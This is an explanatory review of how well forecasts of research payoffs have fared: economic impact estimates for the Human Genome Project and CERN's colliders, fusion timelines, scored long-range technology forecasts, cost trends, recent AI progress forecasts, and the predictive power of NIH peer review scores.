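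A spending effect is a benefit only if the people and equipment would otherwise have been idle. If a project's technicians could have found other work, their wages measure what the country gave up to have them do the research. Cost-benefit analysis therefore counts salaries as a cost. Critics quoted in Scientific American's *What is the Human Genome Worth?* objected that Battelle had counted some of the Human Genome Project's costs, including salaries, as benefits. The economist Bruce Weinberg defended Battelle's analysis as "conventional and reasonably done, for what it is".

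Battelle tried to separate the spending effects from what it called functional impacts, such as new products in medicine, farming and forensic science. But the $796 billion also includes activity by the whole genomics industry, while the cost leaves out firms' own investment. If a firm invests $10 million of its own money and sells $11 million of test kits, the sales count towards the return but the $10 million doesn't count towards the cost. Output also counts sales at each stage, so the price of an enzyme is counted once when the kit maker buys it and again in the price of the kit. The personal income figure, which avoids that double counting, is less than a third as large.

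These objections don't show that the Human Genome Project was a bad investment. The knowledge it produced could be worth more or less than $796 billion, but Battelle's model was not designed to measure that value. Politicians used the figure as if it did. *Did the human genome project really have a trillion dollar impact?* (2013) reports that President Barack Obama cited it that year as a reason to invest in basic science, which makes it an implicit forecast for the next programme. In June 2013 Battelle raised its estimate to $965 billion, or $178 per dollar invested. The Scientist (2013) reports that many analysts were unconvinced, and that some thought the project should be judged by its effect on health.

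### Particle colliders

The physicists who proposed CERN's colliders did not promise cures or industries, so economists forecasting their payoff had to decide what to count. *Forecasting the Socio-Economic Impact of the Large Hadron Collider* (Florio, Forte and Sirtori, 2016) analysed the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the underground ring where physicists discovered the Higgs boson in 2012. It used records up to 2013 and forecast the rest, so it is only partly *ex ante*. The *Future Circular Collider Feasibility Study Report* (2025) includes a wholly *ex ante* analysis of the LHC's proposed successor, the Future Circular Collider (FCC). That analysis covers the first of two machines planned for the new tunnel, from 2024 to 2064.

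| Benefit | How the analysts priced it | LHC (billion euros) | FCC (billion Swiss francs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers | Time spent writing and citing them, at scientists' pay | 0.3 | 2.8 |
| Training of young researchers | Extra earnings over their careers | 5.5 | 5.0 |
| Suppliers | Gains from later business with other customers | 2.1 | 9.6 |
| Free software | Money that users save | 3.3 | 4.4 |
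| Visitors and media audiences | Travel costs and time | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| Knowledge for its own sake | A survey of what people would pay | 3.2 | Not counted |
| Unforeseen uses of discoveries | Not priced | 0 | Not counted |
| **Total benefit** | | 16.4 | 24.0 |
| **Total cost** | | 13.5 | 20.0 |
| **Net value** | | 2.9 | 4.0 |

All the amounts except the survey figure are present values, at a discount rate of 3% for the LHC and 2.8% for the FCC. The benefit-cost ratio is about 1.2 for both. The FCC costs include scientists' pay, but the LHC costs exclude it because Florio and colleagues assumed it equals the value of the papers those scientists write, so the two cancel out.

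The last benefit in the table is the value of future uses of a discovery, which Florio and colleagues called the quasi-option value and set to zero. They argued that nobody can predict how society will use the Higgs boson, that the value is at least not negative, and that any number would be a guess. They expected the zero to make their total too low. The FCC analysts also left out unplanned high-value spin-offs and entirely new technologies.

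The LHC forecast consists almost entirely of benefits other than the physics, such as training, software and supplier contracts. These would have been worth about the same if nobody had found the Higgs boson. In *Some remarks concerning the Cost/Benefit Analysis applied to LHC at CERN*, Schopper (2015), who directed CERN in the 1980s, complained that scientific knowledge, the reason for building the LHC, made up less than 2% of its calculated benefits. He doubted that the worth of a result can be judged from the hours spent on it.

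The LHC's estimated benefits exceed its costs only if they include a survey-based estimate of what people would pay for its research. Florio and colleagues asked 1,027 university students in Italy, Spain, France and the UK whether they would pay nothing, €0.50, €1 or €2 a year for 30 years towards LHC research, and 73% chose a positive amount. The economists applied the answers to 73% of adults with higher education in CERN's member states, added an amount for other countries, and reached a total of €3.2 billion. Without that sum, costs exceed benefits by about €0.3 billion. The total is undiscounted, and discounting the payments at 3% would cut it to about €2.1 billion. But the economists also assumed that people without higher education would pay nothing and that nobody would pay more than €2 a year, and both assumptions lower the estimate.

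The LHC forecast also included a probability, which few forecasts of basic research do. It gave a range of likely values for each of 19 uncertain quantities, such as the number of software users and the extra pay of former students. A computer drew 10,000 random combinations of these values and calculated the net value each time. The result was negative in fewer than 9% of them, hence the claim of about a 90% chance that benefits exceed costs. That figure assumes that the list of benefits and the way of pricing them are right. It does not account for the chance that students' survey answers are a poor guide to what taxpayers would pay, or for the choice to charge the LHC only 10% of CERN's general administrative costs. Florio and colleagues found that the net value stays positive only up to a share of 75%, and Schopper judged the uncertainty from this choice to be about as large as the net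 value.

The LHC analysis avoids Battelle's main error. Florio and colleagues did not count the profit that a firm makes on a CERN contract, because that profit is part of the cost of the machine. They counted only what firms earned later from other customers thanks to what they had learned. They assumed that each euro of high-technology orders led to €3 of extra sales and that about 13% of those sales was profit, which gives a benefit of 39 cents, compared with €3 under an output measure.

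The FCC analysis puts suppliers' gains at 9.6 billion francs, nearly half the total cost, compared with about 15% of the cost for the LHC. If suppliers gained only 15% this time, the FCC's benefits would fall short of its costs by about 2.6 billion francs. The comparison is rough because the two teams defined costs differently, but it shows that the positive result depends heavily on supplier gains. The result also depends on building costs, for which the *Future Circular Collider Feasibility Study Report* gives a range of 5% below to 20% above the estimated investment. An overrun of 20% would roughly halve the net value, and one of 39% would eliminate it. The analysts acknowledged that planners of large projects tend to underestimate costs and suggested a probabilistic version as a next step, but they gave no probability of a positive net value. According to *Early-Career Researchers' Perspective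 on Future Colliders* (2024), an earlier model had put the benefits 35% above the costs, so the estimated margin has already shrunk.

Neither forecast can be checked against results yet. Florio and colleagues ended their account in 2025, when they expected CERN to shut the LHC down, and they left out a planned upgrade. CERN now expects to run the upgraded machine until about 2040. The forecast extra earnings of former students run to 2065, and the Higgs boson still has no practical application. In *Europe wants to build the biggest particle accelerator on Earth* (2026), the particle physicist Canelli thinks the scientific case for the FCC is clear but its construction is far from guaranteed, and recalls that the US Congress cancelled another giant collider, the Superconducting Super Collider, in 1993. WinFuture reported in October that CERN faced difficult negotiations over about €16 billion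 (*Nachfolger des LHC*, 2026). A forecast that assumes the machine will be finished leaves out the possibility of cancellation, in which case taxpayers bear part of the cost and get few of the benefits.

### Fusion power

A fusion power plant would generate electricity from the heat released when light atomic nuclei join. Researchers have worked on it since the 1950s, and forecasts of the first plant go back nearly as far. Takeda, Keeley and Managi (2023), in *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?*, searched journals, reports and magazines for statements about when fusion power would arrive and found 45, dated 1986 to 2022. Some refer to the first demonstration plant to send power to the grid, and others to a commercial plant. The table shows ten of them. The implied dates and the last column compare each forecast with the situation in late 2026, when no fusion plant had yet supplied a grid.

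| Year of forecast | What was forecast | Years to go | Implied date | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | Large-scale commercial use | 25 to 40 | 2015 at the earliest, probably 2030 or later | Open |
| 1992 | Commercial power | 40 or 50 | 2032 to 2042 | Open |
| 2000 | Demonstration | At least 25 | 2025 or later | Open |
| 2005 | Demonstration plant | 20 | 2025 | Missed |
| 2006 | Commercial power | At least 20 | 2026 or later | Open |
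| 2012 | Electricity, in a European roadmap | 38 | 2050 | Open |
| 2016 | Commercial power | 10 | 2026 | Missed |
| 2019 | European demonstration plant | 31 | 2050s | Open |
| 2021 | US pilot plant | 19 | 2040 | Open |
| 2022 | First grid power, according to most fusion companies | 8 | 2030s at the earliest | Open |

Several of the open forecasts are nearly impossible to get wrong. A forecast in 2000 that fusion was "at least 25 years away" would have been wrong only if fusion had arrived before 2025.

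Takeda and colleagues fitted a curve to the statements and concluded that the old joke that fusion is always 30 years away is no longer true. They estimated that scientists thought fusion was 19.3 years away in 1993, 28.3 in 2003, 27.8 in 2013 and 17.8 in 2023. These estimates put its arrival in 2012, 2031, 2041 and 2041. The expected date therefore slipped by almost three decades in the first 20 years and then held steady for ten. That is some improvement, though the date could still be wrong.

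The data are too weak to support the precision of these estimates. About a dozen of the 45 statements are versions of the joke itself, which Takeda and colleagues entered as forecasts of 30, 40 or 50 years, reasoning that writers who repeat it probably share the sentiment. Only one statement about a demonstration plant dates from before 2000, so the figure for 1993 is based on almost no data. When they fitted straight lines instead, the wait for a demonstration plant shrank by 2.5 years per decade, so the expected date receded by 7.5 years per decade. Neither straight line was statistically significant.

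The plasma physicist Peter Turchi, drawing on 60 years in the field, recalled in *Fusion power's future* (2022) that when the research programmes were 10 years old, the reactor was expected to be 10 years away, and when they were 20 years old, it was expected to be 20 years away. This pattern resembles the Lindy effect, in which the longer something has lasted, the longer it is expected to continue.

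Individual roadmaps slipped in the same way. In 2012, European planners aimed for fusion electricity by 2050. According to the BBC report *Fusion energy pushed back beyond 2050* (2017), they later moved the target to the second half of the century, largely because of delays to ITER, the international experimental reactor in France.

Private companies are now much more optimistic. Physics World (2021) reported that most companies in an industry survey that year expected to supply the grid in the 2030s. Enlit, an energy conference organiser, lists the current targets. Commonwealth Fusion Systems aims for a net energy gain in 2027 and a grid-scale plant in the early 2030s, and has agreed to sell Google 200 megawatts from the plant. Helion expects to demonstrate electricity production by 2028 and has a contract with Microsoft. These dates are close enough to check soon. The companies need investors,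 so Hitch's warning about aircraft makers who promised too much to win contracts applies to them too. Takeda himself is chief strategist of a fusion start-up, according to Gizmodo.

### Where the forecasts went wrong

In two of these programmes, people treated a scientific success as if it were nearly a practical one. In December 2022 the US National Ignition Facility, which fires lasers at a pellet of fuel, obtained more energy from a fusion reaction than the laser light had delivered to it. But the lasers had drawn far more electricity than they delivered as light, and an analysis from Harvard's Belfer Center puts the facility further from a practical power source than the best magnetic experiments, which also fall short. The genome sequence also gave doctors the text of human DNA but did not show which combinations of small differences cause heart disease. The steps to a sequence or a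 fusion reaction are easier to plan than the steps from there to a treatment or a power station, because many of the later steps depend on things that nobody has discovered yet.

Forecasts erred in both directions. Sequencing became faster and cheaper than people expected, while progress in medicine and fusion was slower. Collins cited a "First Law of Technology", that we overestimate the short-term effects of new technologies and underestimate the long-term ones. The genome and fusion records support the first half. The second half can be used to excuse a failed forecast, and it will take several more decades to test. The fair test of a forecast is to score it against its original date, because a forecaster who keeps postponing the date never has to accept that the forecast was wrong.

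Counting jobs and contracts as returns is a different kind of mistake, one that waiting longer cannot correct. The FCC analysts expected the collider to take 260,000 person-years of work and counted the wages as a cost. Battelle presented 3.8 million job-years as an impact of the Human Genome Project. Under Battelle's approach, a project that needed twice as many people to make the same discovery would look better.

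These cases don't show that most forecasts for large programmes fail, because they were chosen for being famous, and grand promises attract attention, especially when they go unmet. A programme that delivered what its planners expected is much less likely to get a critical article on its tenth anniversary. Even three programmes picked at random would be too few to show this. If only 37% of all such forecasts failed, three out of three would still fail about one time in twenty. Estimating the failure rate requires collecting many forecasts without knowing how they turned out, then scoring them all.

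## Scored long-range forecasts of technology and science

A few researchers have scored whole collections of old forecasts, mostly from lists and reports about technology. Hardly any of these forecasts concern the payoff of basic research, but they are relevant because anyone who forecasts a payoff 20 years ahead also has to guess which technologies will exist by then.

### A hundred innovations by the year 2000

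In *The Year 2000* (1967), Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute listed 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely before the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002), eight experts from industry and universities rated each forecast from 1, for a remarkable prediction that had come true, to 5, for one that made them wonder what the forecasters had been thinking. Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or better. About 45 of the 100 met this standard, according to *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016).

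The best-rated forecasts on Kahn and Wiener's 1967 list included widespread business use of computers and satellite broadcasts straight to people's homes. The worst included human hibernation for months or years and the use of nuclear explosives in mining. When Albright sorted the list into nine fields, about 80% of the forecasts on computers and communication were right, and no other field did better than about 50%. He explains that computing and communication equipment had already been getting cheaper and more capable for years, so Kahn and Wiener only had to assume that this would continue, whereas hibernation had no such trend.

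Kahn and Wiener seem to have been far too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the forecasts. They also printed a second list of 25 less likely innovations, on which they would have bet at even odds, "give or take a factor of five". Muehlhauser translates those odds into probabilities of 17% to 83%, which implies that they gave each item on the main list more than 83%. Fewer than half of the items on the main list came true. The book says that it isn't trying to predict any particular aspect of the future, but few readers would have taken a list headed "very likely" that way.

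### Getting the date right

Albright's panel judged whether an innovation had arrived by 2000. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) used a harder test, whether events happened close to the date forecast. Open Philanthropy chose 17 documents with forecasts at least ten years ahead, including *Limits to Growth* (1972), two NASA reports and a 1964 survey of experts by RAND, but one document had no forecasts of its own. Mullins's team at Bryce Space and Technology, a US consultancy, extracted 769 forecasts from the other 16 and found 761 specific enough to check. The team could establish what had happened for 435 of them, then removed 12 with extreme errors, all of them failures, leaving 423.

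A forecast counted as successful if the event occurred no earlier or later than the predicted date by more than 30% of the time between the forecast and that date. For example, an event forecast in 1990 for 2000 had to occur between 1997 and 2003. About 36% of the forecasts succeeded, and the rate depended on the forecasting method.

| Method | Forecasts | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Extrapolating measured trends | 78 | 49% |
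| Describing trends without numbers | 36 | 42% |
| Computer or mathematical models | 107 | 38% |
| Scenarios and games | 128 | 31% |
| Random guess (calculated) | – | 21% |
| Asking experts | 58 | 17% |

The table leaves out two methods with fewer than ten forecasts each. Mullins concluded that trend analysis beats expert opinion, and the difference is too large to be chance. However, all but one of the expert forecasts came from the 1964 RAND survey, and half the successes for measured trends came from a single NASA report. The comparison is therefore largely between a few documents on different subjects. The RAND experts were guessing about things such as "high-IQ machines" by 2000, which would have been hard to forecast by any method.

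Mullins also concluded that every method did better than guessing, but the statistical test does not support this. The test could only show whether a method was clearly worse than guessing, and the experts' 17% success rate was slightly below the 21% for a guess. The 21% depends on the arbitrary assumption that an event was equally likely to happen in any of 59 years. If the period had been 100 years, random guesses would have succeeded about 12% of the time, less often than the experts.

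Forecasts for more than 20 years ahead succeeded about as often as forecasts for ten years ahead (37% and 34%). The allowed error was three years either way for a ten-year forecast and nine years for a 30-year forecast, so the similar success rates suggest that errors grow roughly in proportion to the number of years ahead.

### Military technology

The most favourable result comes from Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*. They took 81 forecasts about land warfare in 2020 (a few for 2025) from five works of the 1990s: a magazine article, a think-tank report, a book, a set of US Army studies and a novel. Ten senior Army scientists judged how far the forecasts had come true on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 1 (entirely), with four to ten of them rating each forecast. The average score was 0.76.

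As in Albright's study, forecasts about information technology scored much higher than the rest. Those about sensors, communications, electronic warfare and command systems averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65. Forecasts about weapons that fire directly at a visible target, such as guns and lasers, scored only 0.50.

Kott and Perconti contrast their 0.76 with Fye and colleagues' 2013 study of technology forecasts. That study, also by Mullins's firm, used the same 30% rule and found that 38 to 39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of longer-range ones. Much of the gap between 14% and 76% probably comes from the scoring. Kott and Perconti counted a technology as available if, by 2020, a prototype had passed its tests, a company was selling it or an army was trying it out, anywhere in the world. They did not penalize forecasts for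 technologies that arrived early, whereas under the 30% rule a 1996 forecast of a device for 2020 would have failed if the device had appeared in 2010.

Other choices make 0.76 hard to interpret. Kott and Perconti removed the forecasters' caveats, so that "X may be possible if research on Z goes well" became "X will be available". Their list also contains forecasts that contradict each other. One author expected an electromagnetic gun on an aerial gunship, and another expected no such guns on any aircraft or ground vehicle, so one of the two was almost certain to be right. Kott and Perconti were senior figures at the US Army Research Laboratory, and all ten judges worked for the Army, which pays for long-term research partly on the strength of such forecasts.

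### Why these records teach so little

Muehlhauser hoped to use studies like these to decide how far Open Philanthropy should rely on long-range forecasts. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), he found it hard to learn much from them, including the Mullins study that his own organisation had paid for. Three of his reasons apply to all three collections.

Many of the forecasts are vaguely worded. The RAND experts predicted that reliable weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, but didn't say how accurate a forecast had to be to count as reliable. They also expected soldiers to have a lightweight rocket weapon by 1984. Armies had used the bazooka since 1942, so Mullins's team suspected it had misunderstood the prediction. The team needed at least a moderate amount of interpretation for 41% of the forecasts it verified. Albright's judges differed greatly over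 how many of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts had come true, and Kott and Perconti's judges often had to guess which system a forecaster had in mind.

Most forecasters gave no probabilities, so nobody can test their calibration. Mullins's team counted any probability of 60% or more as a prediction that the event would happen, and any of 40% or less as a prediction that it would not, so forecasts of 60% and 99% were scored the same way. Kott and Perconti removed caveats, which also hid differences in confidence.

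There is also no good baseline, meaning the score that someone with ordinary knowledge would have got on the same questions. If most engineers in 1996 already expected small drones to find targets for artillery, correctly forecasting it shows no special skill. Kott and Perconti cite one study that allows a rough comparison with chance. In 1981 researchers wrote 18 scenarios for mental health care over the next 30 years, and a panel predicted that nine would happen and nine would not. Thirteen predictions were right. Coin tosses would do at least that well about one time in 20, so the panel probably had some skill, but an informed outsider might have done just as well.

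Muehlhauser adds that the forecasters had little incentive to try hard, since most of them had no reason to expect anyone to check their forecasts. He also doubts that old exercises reveal much about forecasters who use better methods today.

Kott and Perconti acknowledged that their study did not count technologies that arrived without anyone having forecast them. For research, this is the most serious gap. A panel in 1996 that correctly forecast nine minor devices but failed to forecast one that changed warfare would score 100%. By Nelson's argument, a council's list of possible uses for the bacteria research would have the same gap.

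### Forecasts with probabilities

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, avoided several of these problems by asking for probabilities from the start. He asked 13 people in 1988 and another 34 in 1997 how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged whether the borders of particular countries would change. The last of these forecasts came due in 2022, and Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored them in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*.

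They used the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A 90% forecast scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. If Kahn and Wiener meant 90% for each of their 100 innovations, they would score 0.45.

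| Forecasts, all horizons together | Specialists | Others | Base rate for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| New nuclear powers | 0.034 | 0.057 | about 0.08 |
| Border changes | 0.097 | 0.092 | 0.13 |

The last column shows the score of a hypothetical forecaster who knew in advance how often such events would happen and gave every country that same probability. Nobody had that information in 1988 or 1997, so it is a demanding baseline, and both groups beat it on both subjects. Specialists in nuclear weapons did clearly better than the other forecasters, mainly through better discrimination, but specialists in border disputes did not. Errors grew with the length of the forecast, about two and a half times as fast for borders as for nuclear weapons.

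Tetlock and colleagues were cautious in their claims. They had chosen subjects that change slowly, to give forecasters a fair chance, and the period was calm. The samples were small, with only four nuclear specialists in 1988 and 11 in 1997. The probability scale went up in steps of 10%, so many people rounded small risks down, and 65% of all answers were zero. The questions also covered a known list of countries, several of which already had weapons programmes. Answering them is closer to predicting whether a particular grant will lead to a patent than to predicting what the patent will be worth.

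The study contains two practical lessons for a council that wants 20-year forecasts. Averaging many people's answers helped most for the longest forecasts, and a plain average then did slightly better than a more elaborate method. People also tend to underestimate how a small risk builds up. If an event has probability *f* in each period, and the periods are independent, then

chance of at least one event in *T* periods = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*

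A 10% chance over five years therefore becomes 41% over 25 years. Most people whose five-year forecast was 10% or more did not raise it this much, though nuclear weapons specialists came closest.

Open Philanthropy has applied the same approach to its own grants. The staff member who investigates a grant can record predictions such as "70% chance that the grantee will have staff in two more countries by 2018", and usually marks them true or false later. By March 2022 the staff had made 2,850 predictions and scored 743 of them. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto 2022) reports an average Brier score of 0.217, a little better than 0.25, which is a fair baseline here because about half the predictions came true. Calibration was good except on predictions of 90% or higher, which came true only slightly more than half the time, though there were just eight of these. The predictions were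 weak at distinguishing events that happened from events that didn't. Prieto notes that staff made most of the predictions in seconds or minutes.

These results may overstate the staff's accuracy, because the person who made a prediction usually also scored it. Another 487 predictions were overdue for scoring, and they are probably not a random sample. Longer forecasts were about as accurate as shorter ones, but only 13% of predictions were for four or more years ahead, and Prieto suspects that staff avoided long-range questions that seemed hopeless. Most predictions were about milestones such as hiring, not about benefits. For the bacteria grant, the equivalent would be a forecast that the laboratory will have hired its two postdocs by next year, and a council could get good at such forecasts without getting better at forecasting the grant's results in 2046.

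### Why trends in cost continue

Albright and Mullins both found the best results where forecasters could extend a trend. In *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015), Farmer and Lafond tested the simplest way of doing this on the costs of 53 technologies. For each past date, they forecast later costs using only the data available then and compared the forecasts with actual costs.

Their method generalises Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. They assumed that the logarithm of a technology's cost, *y*, changes each year by a fixed amount plus a random shock:

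*y* in year *t* = *y* in year *t* − 1 + *μ* + shock

Here *μ* is the average yearly change, which differs between technologies and is negative if the cost is falling. To forecast the cost *τ* years ahead, one adds *τ* times the average past change to today's value of *y*. The forecast can go wrong in two ways. New shocks will accumulate over the *τ* years, and the estimate of *μ* is imperfect because it comes from a limited number of past changes, *m*. If the yearly shocks are independent and have a standard deviation of *K*, the variance of the error is

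*K*² (*τ* + *τ*² / *m*)

For a hypothetical technology whose cost has fallen by about 10% a year for 20 years, with *K* = 0.1, the forecast for 20 years ahead is 14% of today's cost. The standard deviation of the error is 0.63 on the logarithmic scale, a factor of about 1.9, so there is a roughly two-thirds chance that the cost will be between 7% and 25% of today's. The forecast is imprecise but useful, because the technology will almost certainly be much cheaper. With only five years of past data, the range widens to between 5% and 37%.

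In real data, a good or bad year often carries over into the next, and Farmer and Lafond found that their formula matched the actual errors well once they allowed for this. They could then attach probabilities to their forecasts, such as a 5% chance that solar panels would cost as much in 2030 as in 2013. The inflation-adjusted price per watt had already fallen by a factor of about 2,330 since 1956. Costs don't always fall, though. Coal prices have shown no long-run trend in 150 years, and US nuclear power became two or three times as expensive, while for decades experts' forecasts of nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three.

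A common alternative is the experience curve, or Wright's law, which ties the fall in cost to the total number of units produced. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found it only slightly more accurate than a plain time trend. The two methods usually erred in the same direction and by a similar amount.

These methods work because many engineers and firms keep making small improvements to something that already exists, so no single success or failure matters much. A new discovery has no history of such improvements, so *m* in the formula is zero and the error is infinite. The French physicist Edmond Becquerel found in 1839 that light could produce an electric current, more than a century before solar power had a price to extrapolate. All 53 technologies in the study had become products with a recorded cost, so the study contains no information on how many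 discoveries never get that far.

A cost trend is also not a forecast of benefits. The cost of sequencing DNA fell quickly, while the treatments Collins had expected from it arrived late or not at all. And a trend for a whole technology can't show how much any one grant contributed.

### Artificial intelligence and forecasts that were too slow

Forecasts for genomic medicine and fusion were generally too early, whereas most recent forecasts for artificial intelligence (AI) have been too late. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of AI forecasts with the outcomes. Some of the forecasts came from a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, with which Tetlock is affiliated. Todd joined the panel in August 2025. Its questions also went to AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are people with unusually good records of predicting world events.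 The table gives some of the results from *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026).

| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd, higher than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
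| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | Apparently in September 2026, though formal validation could take years |

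Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Todd had given only a 7% chance that AI would solve a problem like the one in the last row by the end of 2027.

Todd gives two reasons for his errors. AI had started to improve faster in 2024, and he didn't know whether that would last, so he often forecast a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also read the test scores on the wrong scale. When scores grow by a constant proportion, a rise from 2% to 4% represents as much progress as one from 10% to 20%, and a forecaster who expects equal steps will guess far too low. Even with plenty of data, a forecaster has to choose which years to use and what scale to plot them on.

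At least one well-known forecast overestimated the speed of progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, described AI systems automating their own development and becoming superhuman during 2027. Two of its authors, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measured progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the forecast speed, an estimate they later revised to about 75%. They were grading their own work, but the forecasts were specific enough for others to grade them too. The 70 to 90% range that Todd cites also comes from the *AI 2027* team's blog.

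Todd's collection is weaker evidence against forecasters than it seems from the number of misses. He chose the examples. They also all come from one field over a short period, so a single unexpected change in the pace of progress made most of the forecasts wrong. A funder with many grants in one field faces the same risk of correlated errors.

Most forecasters, including Todd, did correctly expect AI to have had no large effect on economic output or employment by now. That outcome is the closest to what a finance ministry means by payoff, but a forecast that little will change in 18 months is one of the easiest economic forecasts to get right.

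## Tests of peer review: can experts pick the projects that will pay off?

Most funders choose projects by asking other scientists to judge the applications. The NIH, the main US funder of medical research, has kept its reviewers' scores for decades, and researchers can look up what the funded projects went on to publish. Peer review therefore has a far larger record than the old technology forecasts, and that record covers real research projects.

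### How an application gets its score

At the NIH, at least three members of a panel called a study section read each application and rate its likely overall impact from 1 (best) to 9. The panel then meets to discuss roughly the better half of the applications. After discussing an application, every member rates it, including those who wrote no review, and the average rating determines its percentile score. If the bacteria project goes to a panel with 200 applications and 23 others do at least as well, its percentile score is 12 (24 out of 200), by the definition in Lindner and Nakamura's *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores* (2015).

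For most of the period researchers have studied, each NIH institute funded applications roughly in order of percentile until its money ran out. The worst percentile that still won a grant, often between 10 and 20, was called the *payline*. Reviewers judge significance, method, originality, the applicant and the laboratory, but they don't estimate citations or patents.

### Two readings of the same grants

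The economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha published the largest test in 2015, covering 137,215 R01 grants, the NIH's main type, funded between 1980 and 2008. For each grant, they counted the papers that acknowledged it within five years, the citations to those papers up to 2013, and the patents that cited the grant or its papers.

A good score might only reflect a good CV, so Li and Agha tested whether reviewers add information beyond the CV. They compared grants from the same study section and year, adjusting for the applicant's past papers, citations, grants, experience and institution. The table shows the remaining difference in outcomes associated with a score one standard deviation (about 10 points) worse.

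| Outcome | Change for a score 10 points worse |
|---|---|
| Papers | 7% fewer |
| Citations | 15% fewer |
| Papers among the most cited 0.1% | 22% fewer |
| Patents | 14% fewer |

The gap in citations was about 20% before the adjustment for past publications, so reviewers evidently learned something from the proposals that was not in the publication lists. The differences were largest among the best scores and the most cited papers, which is encouraging if most of the payoff comes from a few large successes.

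A year later, Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the 102,740 grants in the same data that had scored 20 or better, where zero is the best possible score. Most funding decisions now fall in this range. The score barely separated the more cited half of the grants from the less cited half, with an AUC of 0.54, where 0.5 is chance. The more cited half had an average score of 9.2 and the less cited half 9.9, while scores within each half had a standard deviation of 5.6, so the two groups overlapped almost entirely. The score explained about 1% of the variation in citations. Of the 1,987 grants with a score of zero, 17% produced no citations.

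These results are consistent because scores can predict a difference in total citations across many grants while being nearly useless for choosing between two. The average grant in Li and Agha's data received 291 citations, with a standard deviation of 574. The 15% gap for a 10-point difference in score is about 43 citations, or 0.08 of a standard deviation. Suppose a council has two applications from similar scientists, with scores of 5 and 15. If citations follow a log-normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation, the one with the better score would end up with more citations about 54 times in 100. Over 10,000 grants, scores 10 points better would correspond to about 430,000 more citations.

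Fang and colleagues' figures imply a larger gap, 9.6 citations per point, or 96 for ten points. They did not adjust for field, year or the applicant's record, and they looked only at the range where Li and Agha found the steepest differences. So the two teams largely agree about the size of the effect, but differ over whether to judge it by the average or by the individual grant.

In his review *What does peer review know?*, the economist Matt Clancy prefers Li and Agha's analysis because it uses proportional differences, which suit data as skewed as citations. He also thinks neither study suggests that reviewers are good forecasters. By his reading, a top-scored proposal is about twice as likely to produce a one-in-a-thousand paper as one at the 10th percentile, whereas with very accurate reviewers it might be something like ten times as likely.

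Fang and colleagues concluded that scores are informative only at the very top, because grants scoring 2 or better stood out and neighbouring scores further down did not differ significantly. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research*, a review of ways to pay for basic science, repeats this conclusion. The evidence does not establish it, because the test would usually miss a real decline of 5 or 10 citations per point. With about 5,000 grants at each score and a standard deviation of about 600 citations, the difference between two neighbouring averages has a standard error of about 12.

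### The applications nobody can follow up

Both studies cover only grants that were funded, which makes reviewers look worse than they are. Lindner and Nakamura, who worked at the NIH centre that runs most of its peer review, illustrate the problem with a test for trainee pilots. Its correlation with success in training was 0.64, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Among the 13% of candidates with the best scores, the correlation was only 0.18, because this group excluded the weak candidates the test would have identified.

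The same effect can be large for grants. Suppose that citations fall by 1.6% for each point the score worsens, as Li and Agha estimated, and that the scatter around this trend is the same at every score. The correlation between the score and the logarithm of citations would be about 0.07 among grants scoring 20 or better, but about 0.34 across all applications from 0 to 100. The share of variation explained would rise from 0.5% to 12%. The figures for all applications are probably too high, because Li and Agha found that the trend weakened among worse scores. Nobody can check them directly, because unfunded applications produce no papers that acknowledge a grant.

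Studying the few low-scored applications that won funding is only a limited test of whether reviewers can pick successful projects. Lindner and Nakamura found that institutes chose about 15% of the R01s funded in 2007 and 2008 out of score order because they thought the applications were better than their scores suggested, and often negotiated changes first. A low-scored project may therefore succeed because the institute's staff chose well or because the project improved after review.

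The 2009 US economic stimulus came closer to an experiment because it gave the NIH $1.7 billion for projects it would normally have rejected. Clancy reports that Park, Lee and Kim found normally funded projects produced 13% more papers than the stimulus projects and had a 7% chance of producing one of the most cited 5% of papers, against 4% for the stimulus projects. However, the NIH's heart, lung and blood institute found no clear difference in citations per dollar between 165 of its stimulus grants and 458 ordinary ones. With so few grants, that comparison could easily have missed a gap of the size Li and Agha found.

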